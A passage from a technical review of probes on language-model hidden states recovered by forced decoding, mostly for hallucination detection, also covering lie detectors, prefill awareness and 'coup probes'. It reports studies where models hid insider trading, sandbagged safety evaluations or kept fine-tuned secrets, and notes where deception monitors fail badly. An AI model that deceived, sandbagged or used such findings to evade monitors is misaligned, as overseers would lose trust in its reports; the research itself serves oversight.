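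They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated responses that the probe flags). F1 depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If a share $q$ of responses contain one, flagging every response gives an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$, which is already 0.70 for the restaurants. The table therefore includes a random guess tuned for the highest possible F1.

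| Method | News | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Log-probability of the response | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best other baseline | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Best single-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The expert was a professional annotator who hadn't worked on the original labels but had access to the training data and did a practice round with feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues think the news task was hardest for a person because it requires checking every statement against a long article. The original annotators also agreed least on this task, so a careful judge could often differ from the majority. The probes' higher scores mean that they reproduced the labels better than the expert did, which may be partly because they learned the annotators' habits from thousands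 of these labels.

Finding the hallucinated words is harder. Annotators often disagree about where a span begins and ends, so CH-Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. If $A$ is the set of annotated spans, $P$ the set of predicted spans, and $T_A$ and $T_P$ are all the tokens in each, then recall and precision are

$$r=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}\frac{|s\cap T_P|}{|s|},\qquad p=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s\in P}\frac{|s\cap T_A|}{|s|}$$

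Suppose the annotators marked only "11" in the hurricane summary and the probe flagged "to 11". With one token per word, recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

On this measure the ensemble scored 0.55 on news, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.56 on restaurants, compared with 0.40, 0.84 and 0.56 for the expert. A random guess scored 0.31, 0.75 and 0.13. The ensemble did only slightly better than chance on dialogue, probably because many spans there cover most of the reply. Its restaurant score is far above chance, but the probe still misplaces many of the errors.

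The signal appears early. Some probes reached 95% of their best score by layer 4, and most peaked between layers 10 and 20. On news, the scores rose again after layer 30 and peaked near the end. The ensemble's advantage over the best single layer was not statistically significant, so stopping the forced run at layer 20 would probably be enough for dialogue and restaurants.

### Does it matter whose states they are?

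One of CH-Wang and colleagues' tests requires forced decoding. They ran the 13B model's responses through Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B and trained new probes on the resulting states. They report no statistically significant difference in detection among the three models, but don't give the scores.

The 13B model wrote these responses, so the 7B and 70B models have no original states to recover. If probes on their states work about as well, the probes must use information that is available to a model that only processes the finished text. This makes sense for these tasks. For example, the article gives a maximum of nine hurricanes and the summary gives 11, so any capable model can represent the mismatch from the text alone.

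Because a forced run produces the same hidden states as generation, any information found only in the states of the model that wrote the text must come from that model's weights. Those weights reflect what the model learned in training and where its knowledge has gaps. CH-Wang and colleagues tested whether a probe needs states computed with those particular weights, and for these tasks it apparently doesn't.

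This evidence is limited because the dialogue test set has only about 185 responses, a fifth of the dialogue data, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The three models also belong to one family and were trained on similar data, so they may be uncertain about the same things.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, compared less similar models on a task without source documents. Five models from four families wrote long factual answers from memory. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check the names, dates, citations and other specifics in them, and its labels matched human judgments in 84% of 50 checked cases. They trained a probe for each model on its own answers, then ran the other models' answers through that model and applied the probe. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a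 detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC on other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers.

Larger models made better detectors, and all the probes did worse on answers written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a large model may state true facts that a smaller one doesn't know. Along with these probes, they trained adapters that changed the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect. Their result therefore shows how well a model can be trained to detect hallucinations in another model's text, and probes on states recovered from an unmodified model might do less well.

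A model's own states seem to have a small advantage on some factual questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own state at the last token of the question or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no general advantage. But on about 80% of the factual questions, the models were both right or both wrong, so a probe that predicts one model's success will mostly predict the other's too.

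Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the model's own states instead of another model's raised AUROC on factual questions by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which is consistent with it coming from the model's own memory of facts. They found no advantage in mathematics. These probes used only the question. A finished answer would give another model more information, so the advantage might be smaller for stored responses.

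### Detecting unsupported claims with an observer model

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, built a detector that uses the states of an observer model, which processes another author's response by forced decoding. The detector never uses the author's own states. They say they know of no earlier work that probed a model that hadn't written the response. CH-Wang and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues had already run such tests, but neither group used them as the basis for a detector meant to work on text by any author.

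The detector is for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and puts them in the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Join the documents, the question and the response, and run the observer over them once.
2. Take the states at one middle layer and average them over the response tokens.
3. Rescale each entry to have the same variance, then keep only the 512 directions along which the averages vary most.
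4. Apply logistic regression to predict whether the response contains anything the documents don't support.

Steps 3 and 4 combine into one linear probe on the averaged state $\mathbf h$:

$$p=\sigma(\tilde{\mathbf w}^{\top}\mathbf h+\tilde b),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf w}=\mathbf S^{-1}\mathbf W\mathbf w$$

where $\mathbf S$ contains the standard deviations of the entries, $\mathbf W$ the 512 directions and $\mathbf w$ the regression weights. Once the observer has processed the text, the probe needs only one multiplication of two vectors.

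Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probes on 15,090 labelled responses from the RAGTruth dataset and tested them on another 2,700, of which 34.9% contained unsupported claims. Six models wrote the responses, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, whose hidden states are available only to OpenAI. They compared the probes with baselines including MiniCheck, a model that checks claims against documents, and LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on RAGTruth's labels to mark unsupported spans. They also asked each observer directly whether the response contained anything unsupported.

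| Method | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5 3B | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 7B | 0.884 | 0.752 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.888 | 0.755 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5 14B probe averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

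For all four observers, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.166 higher than the observer's own answer achieved. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the hidden states carry information that the answer doesn't. However, the probe learned from 15,090 labelled examples, while the observer saw none and answered a single untuned prompt. LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same labels. The best probe's AUROC was 0.030 higher than LettuceDetect's, with a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.045, but the probe's F1 at the default threshold was lower. Averaging the two methods' scores helps because they make partly different mistakes.

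The headline figures somewhat overstate how well the probes detect unsupported claims. GPT-4 produced such claims in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral 7B in 55.8%, so a probe could score above chance just by telling their styles apart. When Rathmayr and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each of the six models that wrote the responses and averaged the results, the best probe scored 0.857 instead of 0.894. Response length explains little of its performance, since its AUROC was still 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length.

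To test the probe on models whose responses it hadn't seen, the researchers trained it without one author model at a time, and without any of the prompts used in the evaluation. The AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual authors. They estimate that a new author lowers the AUROC by about 0.02 at most. However, all six authors date from 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes.

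*Grounding Probes* doesn't compare the observer's states with the author's own under the same conditions, so it's unknown how much accuracy the observer loses, if any. The closest comparison is with ReDeEP, an earlier method that uses the author's internal states. On Llama 2 13B's responses, ReDeEP reached an AUROC of 0.824 and the best observer probe reached 0.916, but ReDeEP didn't learn from RAGTruth's training labels.

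Some design choices matter a great deal. In a smaller experiment, averaging over the response gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80. Using only the second-to-last response token gave 0.63 to 0.70, and using the last prompt token gave 0.52, as expected for a state computed before the response begins. The final layer was 0.05 to 0.08 worse than the best middle layer. Without step 3's limit of 512 directions, one probe overfitted, with an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on the test data. Stronger regularisation fixed this as well as the limit did.

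Rathmayr and colleagues also mention that AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally trained a probe at one numerical precision and applied it at another. This is far more than one would expect from Khatri's comparison of fp32 and bf16. Rathmayr's team doesn't name the formats, but some of their other experiments used 4-bit weights, which change a model much more than ordinary rounding does.

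### From one task to another

CH-Wang and colleagues tested each probe on the two tasks it wasn't trained on. The table gives response-level F1 for probes trained on equal amounts of data.

| Tested on | Trained on news | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

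Compared with a random guess, the probes' performance on tasks they weren't trained on was uneven, though the paper describes it as a lack of generalisation. Probes trained on the other tasks did almost as well on news as the probe trained on news. On dialogue they were only slightly better than a random guess, and on restaurants they were no better or far worse. Training on two tasks together barely helped with the third.

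CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned features specific to each task, in which case more varied training data could help, or that there may be no common hallucination signal to learn. The different annotation rules probably contributed too, since a probe trained on the news task would not learn to flag "high prices" for a restaurant that costs more than £30. F1 also depends on the threshold. A new task can shift all of a probe's scores down, so that the probe flags almost nothing even if it still ranks responses fairly well.

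AUROC doesn't have that weakness, but the observer probes still transferred unevenly by this measure. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval, another hallucination dataset. The four probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, which RAGTruth doesn't contain. They did even worse on summaries, at 0.64 to 0.70, although RAGTruth does contain summaries.

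### From constructed errors to real ones

Labelling a model's real mistakes is slow, so it would be convenient to train probes on errors researchers construct. CH-Wang and colleagues call these errors "synthetic" hallucinations and the ones Llama 2 produced itself "organic" hallucinations. The synthetic sets use human-written responses, so forced decoding is the only way to get Llama 2's states for them.

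For news, they used BUMP, an existing set of human-written summaries into which people had inserted errors. For the other two tasks, they changed the source facts and left the responses unchanged. For example, a response that called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century became unfaithful when they changed the source to call him one of the least well known. For restaurants, they removed or replaced a random number of the listed attributes, about half on average. Half of the responses in each synthetic set were faithful.

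| Trained on | Tested on | News | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The restaurant probe trained on synthetic errors was nearly perfect on other synthetic errors. On organic errors it scored 0.71, no better than a random guess, while a probe trained on organic errors scored 0.90. The synthetic errors may have been too obvious. A description that contradicts half of its source is easier to detect than one with a single invented detail, and a probe trained on the first kind could easily miss the second.

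The F1 of 0.17 on news is the most extreme result. Flagging every summary in that set would have scored 0.67. If the probe raised no false alarms, it found only about 9% of the hallucinated summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that the result is due to differences between their annotation instructions and those used for BUMP. A shift in the probe's scores could also be responsible, but they don't report AUROC, which would help to check this.

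The table can't show how much of the loss comes from using human-written text, because the synthetic sets also differ from the organic ones in the kind and number of errors and, for two tasks, in whether someone altered the source. Detection can still work on human-written text, since the organic dialogue and restaurant probes scored 0.90 and 0.94 on human-written responses. But probes trained on a model's real mistakes were better at finding that model's real mistakes on all three tasks, which is a good reason to reuse archives of annotated samples.

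At every layer, CH-Wang and colleagues' probes on the synthetic news summaries were better at detecting statements that the article didn't mention than statements that contradicted it, such as the wrong number of hurricanes.

### Answer correctness and deception

Forced decoding suits any property that researchers can label only after a response is complete. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the correctness of reasoning models' intermediate answers. They collected reasoning traces on mathematics and logic problems from six open-weight models. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the answer from each part and judge whether it was correct. After this labelling, they obtained the last layer's state at the last token of each part. They don't use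 the term "forced decoding", but the order of the steps implies that they ran the model over the stored trace.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on logic puzzles to 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems. A probe trained on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues also tested states from earlier in each attempt. A tenth of the way through, the probe's accuracy was only 14 points below its peak of 79%, so the states carried some information about an answer the model hadn't yet written.

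In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found that the probability a model gave its own answer predicted correctness on trivia questions better than a probe did, in all five models they tested with at least 410 million parameters. A forced run already returns these probabilities, so they are an easy baseline for a probe.

Deception has been harder to detect. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) extracted Mistral Small 3.1 24B's states on labelled responses from existing datasets. They trained several kinds of probe and tested them on four kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe about two thirds of the way through the model, and the AUROC of a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

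| Kind of lie | Linear probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending to have some property, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a harmful multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than chance. It means that for a random lie and a random honest response, the probe gives the honest one the higher deception score 87% of the time. The right-hand column shows that the states do differ between lies and honest responses, although a probe trained within one dataset may rely on that dataset's quirks. The probes in that column also had extra input, because Moustafa and colleagues followed each response with a question asking whether it was deceptive, supplied the answer "No" and used the states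 from this added text.

Using the weights of the model that wrote the response probably matters more for detecting lies than for detecting errors in a summary. A model that denies knowing something is lying only if it does know it, and another model can't work that out from the text alone. The lies about gender came from models that researchers had fine-tuned to keep the secret, so only a forced run with the fine-tuned weights would recover the states behind them.

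## Can text that the model did not write stand in for its own?

A forced run can use text by any author. It gives the exact states the model has after those tokens, but these states may not be typical of the model's own writing, and a probe trained on them may do worse on the model's own responses. The drop in performance can be very small for factual errors if the other author's mistakes are natural. The evidence on deception is mixed. In one study, probes trained on simple, contrived examples detected realistic deception almost perfectly. In another, lie detectors trained on a different dataset could raise too many false alarms to be practical.

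### Exact states that may not be typical

The equivalence proof depends only on the tokens, not on who wrote them, so it holds for a newspaper article as well as for the model's own answer.

Suppose a person writes a 20-token answer, and the model gives each token a probability of 1%. The model would write this answer about once in $10^{40}$ attempts, and when it did, it would have the same hidden states as in the forced run. But a probe trained on such answers learns from states that the model practically never reaches on its own.

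A forced run also provides the numbers needed to measure how unusual a text is for the model. The surprise of a response token is $s_i=-\ln \Pr(x_i\mid u,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. The entropy $H_i$ is the average surprise if the token comes from the model's own distribution at that position. For text sampled at a temperature of 1, the average excess surprise

$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-H_i)$$

is therefore close to zero. Off-policy text often gives a positive value, and greedy text a negative one. In the person's answer, every token has a surprise of 4.6. By comparison, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat responses and 1.74 on ordinary web text.

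A response is on-policy only for the prompt that produced it, so a model's own words become off-policy when a researcher moves them to a different prompt. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the first few words of Llama's answer to a request to describe haggis and placed them after a request to think of any food. The model's predictions for the rest of the answer then had higher entropy than they did after the original request. The result was the same for seven other topics. In the base model, which hasn't had chat training, the effect was reversed.

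A common way to collect labelled lies is to instruct a model to lie and then delete the instruction from the prompt. The model wrote these lies itself, but they are off-policy for the prompt that remains. Keeping the instruction avoids this problem, but a probe can then learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie.

### How a forced token can violate an expectation

At each position, a model predicts the next token, and part of that prediction has usually formed by the middle layers. At later positions, the model can access this prediction through attention and compare it with the token that actually came next. The two usually agree during generation, but they may not in a forced run over off-policy text.

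Asvin G. and Lindsey tested what such a mismatch does. They kept the context fixed, appended a single token from a chosen rank of the model's predictions, and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $H'$ the entropy after it and $S$ the token's surprise, the results roughly fit a line:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

A token that was more surprising than expected made the next prediction less certain. The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model and the base model. The offset $\beta$ was strongly negative only when the chat model processed chat-formatted text, where entropy fell even after a token that was only as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found directions in the hidden states that track surprise, and shifting the states along these directions changed the output's entropy. Surprising tokens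 therefore affect the same hidden states that a probe uses.

Anthropic's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* show that a model can use such earlier states to judge whether an answer was its own. The researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. They then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

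The researchers repeated the test after adding a vector that represents the forced word to the hidden states before the answer. The models then said more often that they had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the answer, at the tokens of the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. The researchers describe such abilities as highly unreliable.

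Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar for whole topics in Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer, and it identified a haggis opening as prefilled when it followed the vague food request. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the haggis request. Across five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

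The replacement worked even when it was made after the answer was complete, which left the answer's states unchanged. The model therefore seems to work out who wrote a text when asked, by comparing the text with an expectation stored in the prompt's states. A model can report that a response is off-policy even if the response's states contain no mark of this.

### How much do models register?

Authorship does affect the response states in other ways. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran five chat models over answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and the others was about zero for models of around 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 for those of around 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap.

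They also compared the directions that encode surprise and entropy when Llama processed conversations containing either its own turns or turns by Qwen2.5 3B. The two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular, even though the chat format was the same. An uncertainty probe trained on another model's text could therefore use the wrong direction for the model's own text. They didn't test probes for hallucination or deception, which may rely on other directions.

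*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models can identify text they did not write when asked. The researchers inserted answers or reasoning that mostly contradicted the model's stable preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the contrary insertions, depending on the type, and none of its own text. With stronger prompting, it flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning.

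In another test, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same conversations and replaced some of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, almost none remarked on the replaced turns.

Some of this ability depends on superficial cues. Anthropic's models were much more likely to flag reasoning rewritten in another model's style, and less likely to flag reasoning that imitated the target model's style. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence of authorship, and removing them substantially changed its answers. A probe could use the same cues if they are more common in one class of its training examples.

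### Do probes trained on off-policy text work on the model's own?

Obeso and colleagues ran the closest test for factual errors. They trained two probes for Mistral Small 24B, one on the model's own long answers and the other on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B. The two probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.02. In both cases, a model had made the errors naturally while answering from memory.

Synthetic errors are a worse substitute. Probes that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on them were worse at finding Llama 2's real errors, but the two sets of errors differed in kind as well as authorship, so the result can't be attributed to authorship alone.

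*HACK* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It classifies hallucinations by the model's certainty and by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. A probe trained on a generic dataset detected a model's hallucinations less well than one trained on a dataset built for that model. This makes sense because one model may give a wrong answer for lack of knowledge, while another gives the same answer despite having the knowledge. Relabelling another model's text can't fix this, since the label depends on the probed model's knowledge.

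Detectors that already work on text from several models also do only moderately worse on text from a new one. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a detector on text from each of six models after training it on text from the other five. The mean AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when training included all six. GPT-4's text was hardest, at 0.781, perhaps because GPT-4 makes fewer and different errors.

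*CHORD* (2026) describes a pilot study of what happens when the model that processes the text changes. It used three models of about 8 billion parameters whose hidden states have the same number of entries. Detectors trained on one model's states performed almost at chance when applied directly to another's. A researcher can often keep the same detector when the text comes from a different author, but has to train a new one after changing the model that processes it.

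If the prompt and tokens are the same, a lie produces the same hidden states whether the model or a researcher chose it. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, suggest that hidden states may differ between off-policy and on-policy lies because the model is actively choosing to lie in the on-policy case. Any such difference must come from the contexts in which the two kinds of lie occur. Before a lie that the model is likely to tell, its states already favour the false words, whereas before a forced lie they may favour the truth and give the false words a low probability.

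On-policy lies are also hard to collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues' main dataset contains pairs of truthful and deceptive responses written by people or other models. To get closer to on-policy data, they had the model itself write such pairs and a second model check them, which worked for about 90% of the prompts. They point out that this set isn't strictly on-policy either, because they used special prompts to obtain the lies and kept only verified pairs. They also trained lie detectors on two other datasets and tested them on the main one. One had 1,000 examples with varied pressure to deceive, and the other had 612 simple true and false statements. They report that such a mismatch between training and test data can raise false positive rates to impractical levels, and conclude that the training data must cover the kinds of response the detector will judge. The datasets differ in their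 prompts and kinds of lie, so this result doesn't show how much it matters who wrote the responses.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had more success with simple training data. They trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and on responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat responses, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still don't consider this good enough for a robust defence. The results show that contrived training examples can be enough to detect some realistic deception, but they don't separate the effect of who wrote the text from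 the effect of the situation.

Off-policy text is more likely to work when the label depends on the text alone. An abstract from ICML's Actionable Interpretability workshop describes probes that detect high-stakes interactions, where the text indicates a risk of serious harm. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic data and report a mean AUROC above 0.91 on varied real-world data. A conversation about a medical emergency is high-stakes no matter who wrote it, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

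### PARALLAX and the label "teacher-forced"

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from flaws in the test data. They evaluated 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran the full set of methods only on Llama 3.3 70B and tested the other 11 models with a few methods on two of the datasets.

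Hussain and Kantarcioglu call four of the six datasets "teacher-forced", meaning that the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Those answers can give away the label. Forced decoding as defined here is different, because it adds nothing to the prompt that the response's author had and puts the stored response after it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use forced decoding on all six datasets, since they run each model over the prompt and response together and average the states over the response tokens. Their criticism therefore applies to what the prompts contain, not to how the states are recovered.

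They built a baseline called TxtEmb to measure how much the text alone reveals. It compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer by their shared words, giving rare words more weight. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four datasets. The table shows this baseline next to four of the methods, all on Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a linear probe on the last token's state at one layer. DRIFT, their own method, is a linear probe on the differences between averaged states at four upper layers. The activation-variance probe uses the spread of states across ten sampled completions, and PRISM uses a prompt with a question about truth.

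| Method | HaluEval | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxtEmb, text only | 0.98 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The prompts in RAGTruth and HaluBench don't include answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that the supervised probes SAPLMA and DRIFT still perform well on HaluBench, where both average 0.879 across the 12 models. They also report that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Their results don't quite support the RAGTruth claim, since the activation-variance probe scored 0.78 and PRISM 0.39, both outside that range.

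They also say that "teacher-forcing" inflates AUROC by up to 0.43. When they ran DRIFT on HaluEval again with freely generated responses, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, a drop of 0.34. The 0.43 figure seems to come from a medical dataset, where a combination of methods scored 0.979 and DRIFT alone scored 0.548. That gap is between two detectors, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing answers from the prompt. The 0.34 drop also has several possible causes, because the second run changed who wrote the responses and the kind of error as well as the prompt.

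TxtEmb is also a strange control. Its published formula gives one score for each pair of answers, so it isn't clear how it ranks individual responses. If it compares each response with the reference answer, it uses information a real detector wouldn't have. Its high score would then reflect the unsurprising fact that wrong answers differ from the reference, and wouldn't show that a probe could find the errors from wording alone.

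Text described as "live-generated" may have been written freely by a model other than the one whose states the probe uses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the term for RAGTruth and HaluBench, and say the model responds freely. But the RAGTruth responses, which the expert labels apply to, came from six models from 2023, so they are off-policy for Llama 3.3 70B, a later model. *PARALLAX* doesn't identify the author of the HaluBench responses. All 12 models apparently used the same 500 examples, half labelled as passes and half as failures. If so, the responses are off-policy for at least 11 of the models.

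The poor scores on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX* are more likely due to too little training data than to off-policy text hiding the signal, though differences in method make it hard to be sure. Rathmayr and colleagues trained observer probes that reached AUROCs of almost 0.9 on the same dataset. They had nearly 40 times as much training data as the 400 responses in *PARALLAX*, and their probes had far fewer adjustable weights than DRIFT, which has 49,164 features on Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran the observers with 16-bit rather than 4-bit weights. They cite an earlier result of 0.803 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth responses by Llama models, far above the 0.46 in *PARALLAX*.

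The division into two kinds of dataset also does not predict which probes transfer. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, not far below the 0.804 that a probe trained on HaluBench scored in the same comparison. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored only 0.307 on HaluBench, although RAGTruth and HaluBench both count as live-generated.

### When off-policy text is the better choice

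Some behaviours are too rare to collect from a model's ordinary output. A developer who wants to detect plans to escape or take over can't wait for hundreds of real examples. *Testing few shot coup probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests training a probe on many artificial examples and a few on-policy ones, which the model wrote itself. In toy experiments with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, adding the on-policy examples improved the probe.

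Constructed text also allows closely matched pairs. The off-policy data used by Hollinsworth and colleagues contains about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. Both classes therefore cover the same topics, which an archive of natural responses can't guarantee. The system prompt contains the relevant facts, so each response can be labeled by comparing it with the prompt, without guessing what the model believed.

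A probe trained on text with known labels may still miss natural errors. One of the methods in *PARALLAX* creates its own training pairs by swapping names, changing numbers, reversing negations or adding out-of-bounds claims. It needs no human labels, but on Llama 3.3 70B it reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on RAGTruth and 0.68 on HaluBench. Probes on observer models, as used by Rathmayr and colleagues and in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), don't need to transfer to the model's own text because they are meant for text by other authors.

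### Separating the signal from the author

If a response's author is correlated with its label, a probe can score well by detecting the author. Suppose author A wrote 80% of the hallucinated responses and 20% of the faithful ones, and author B wrote the rest. A probe that only detects whether A wrote a response ranks a random hallucinated response above a random faithful one in $0.8\times0.8=64\%$ of pairs and ties in another 32%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80.

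Calculating AUROC within each author reveals this problem, because in this example the score would be 0.5 for both A and B. Having each author contribute the same share of positive examples to the training data is even better, because then knowing the author doesn't help the probe predict the label. Shuffling the test labels, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did for their highest scores, doesn't reveal the problem. It breaks the label's link to the author as well as to the content, so the score falls to 0.5 whichever one the probe relied on.

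Leaving one author's text out of training tests whether the probe works on an unfamiliar style. It doesn't replace comparing texts by the same author, because a probe that has learned to associate weak models' style with errors could still do well on a new weak model.

A text-only baseline should train on the same labels and the same split as the probe, without access to the reference answers. The simplest baseline uses only response length. On RAGTruth, Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone gave an AUROC of 0.712 on question answering but only 0.515 on summaries and 0.482 on descriptions of structured data. A pooled figure would have hidden the high value for questions. A trained text classifier such as LettuceDetect is a stronger test. If it matches the probe, there is no evidence that the hidden states add anything useful. Even if the probe does better, it may still rely only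 on the text, because a large observer model may process the text better than a small classifier.

Surprise is also worth testing by itself. If the deceptive responses in a dataset come from people and the honest ones from the model, the excess surprise $e$ may separate them even if the probe has learned nothing about deception. In *PARALLAX*, average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.52 on RAGTruth and 0.56 on HaluBench, so this shortcut would be of little use there. Formatting, including any hidden tags that software adds, should be handled the same way in both classes.

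Even a probe that passes all these checks still needs to be tested on the model's own responses to the prompts expected in use. Testing takes far fewer labels than training. With 150 positive and 150 negative responses, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 is about ±0.04, which is narrow enough to detect a drop of 0.1 but not 0.02.

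## When is it still necessary to sample again?

A forced run recovers the hidden states for one response. It can't show what else the model might have answered, or what it would have written if one of those states had been different. Finding out either requires sampling new text from the model, although forced decoding can often handle part of the task.

### How uncertain is the model about its answer?

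If an archive holds one answer to a question about a capital city, we can't tell from that answer whether the model would name the same city every time or only half the time. A forced run returns next-token probabilities, but these mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" start with different tokens, so a model can be certain of the answer and still uncertain about the first token.

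Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping responses that mean the same. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, take the measure from earlier work by Farquhar and others. If $C$ is a group of responses $x$ with the same meaning, its probability given the prompt $u$ and the resulting entropy are

$$\Pr(C\mid u)=\sum_{x\in C}\Pr(x\mid u),\qquad H(u)=-\sum_{C}\Pr(C\mid u)\ln\Pr(C\mid u)$$

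There are far too many possible responses to add up, so Kossen and colleagues sample ten at a temperature of 1. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another compares them, and two responses go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The share of samples in a cluster serves as its probability. If six of the ten answers name one city, three name a second and one names a third, then

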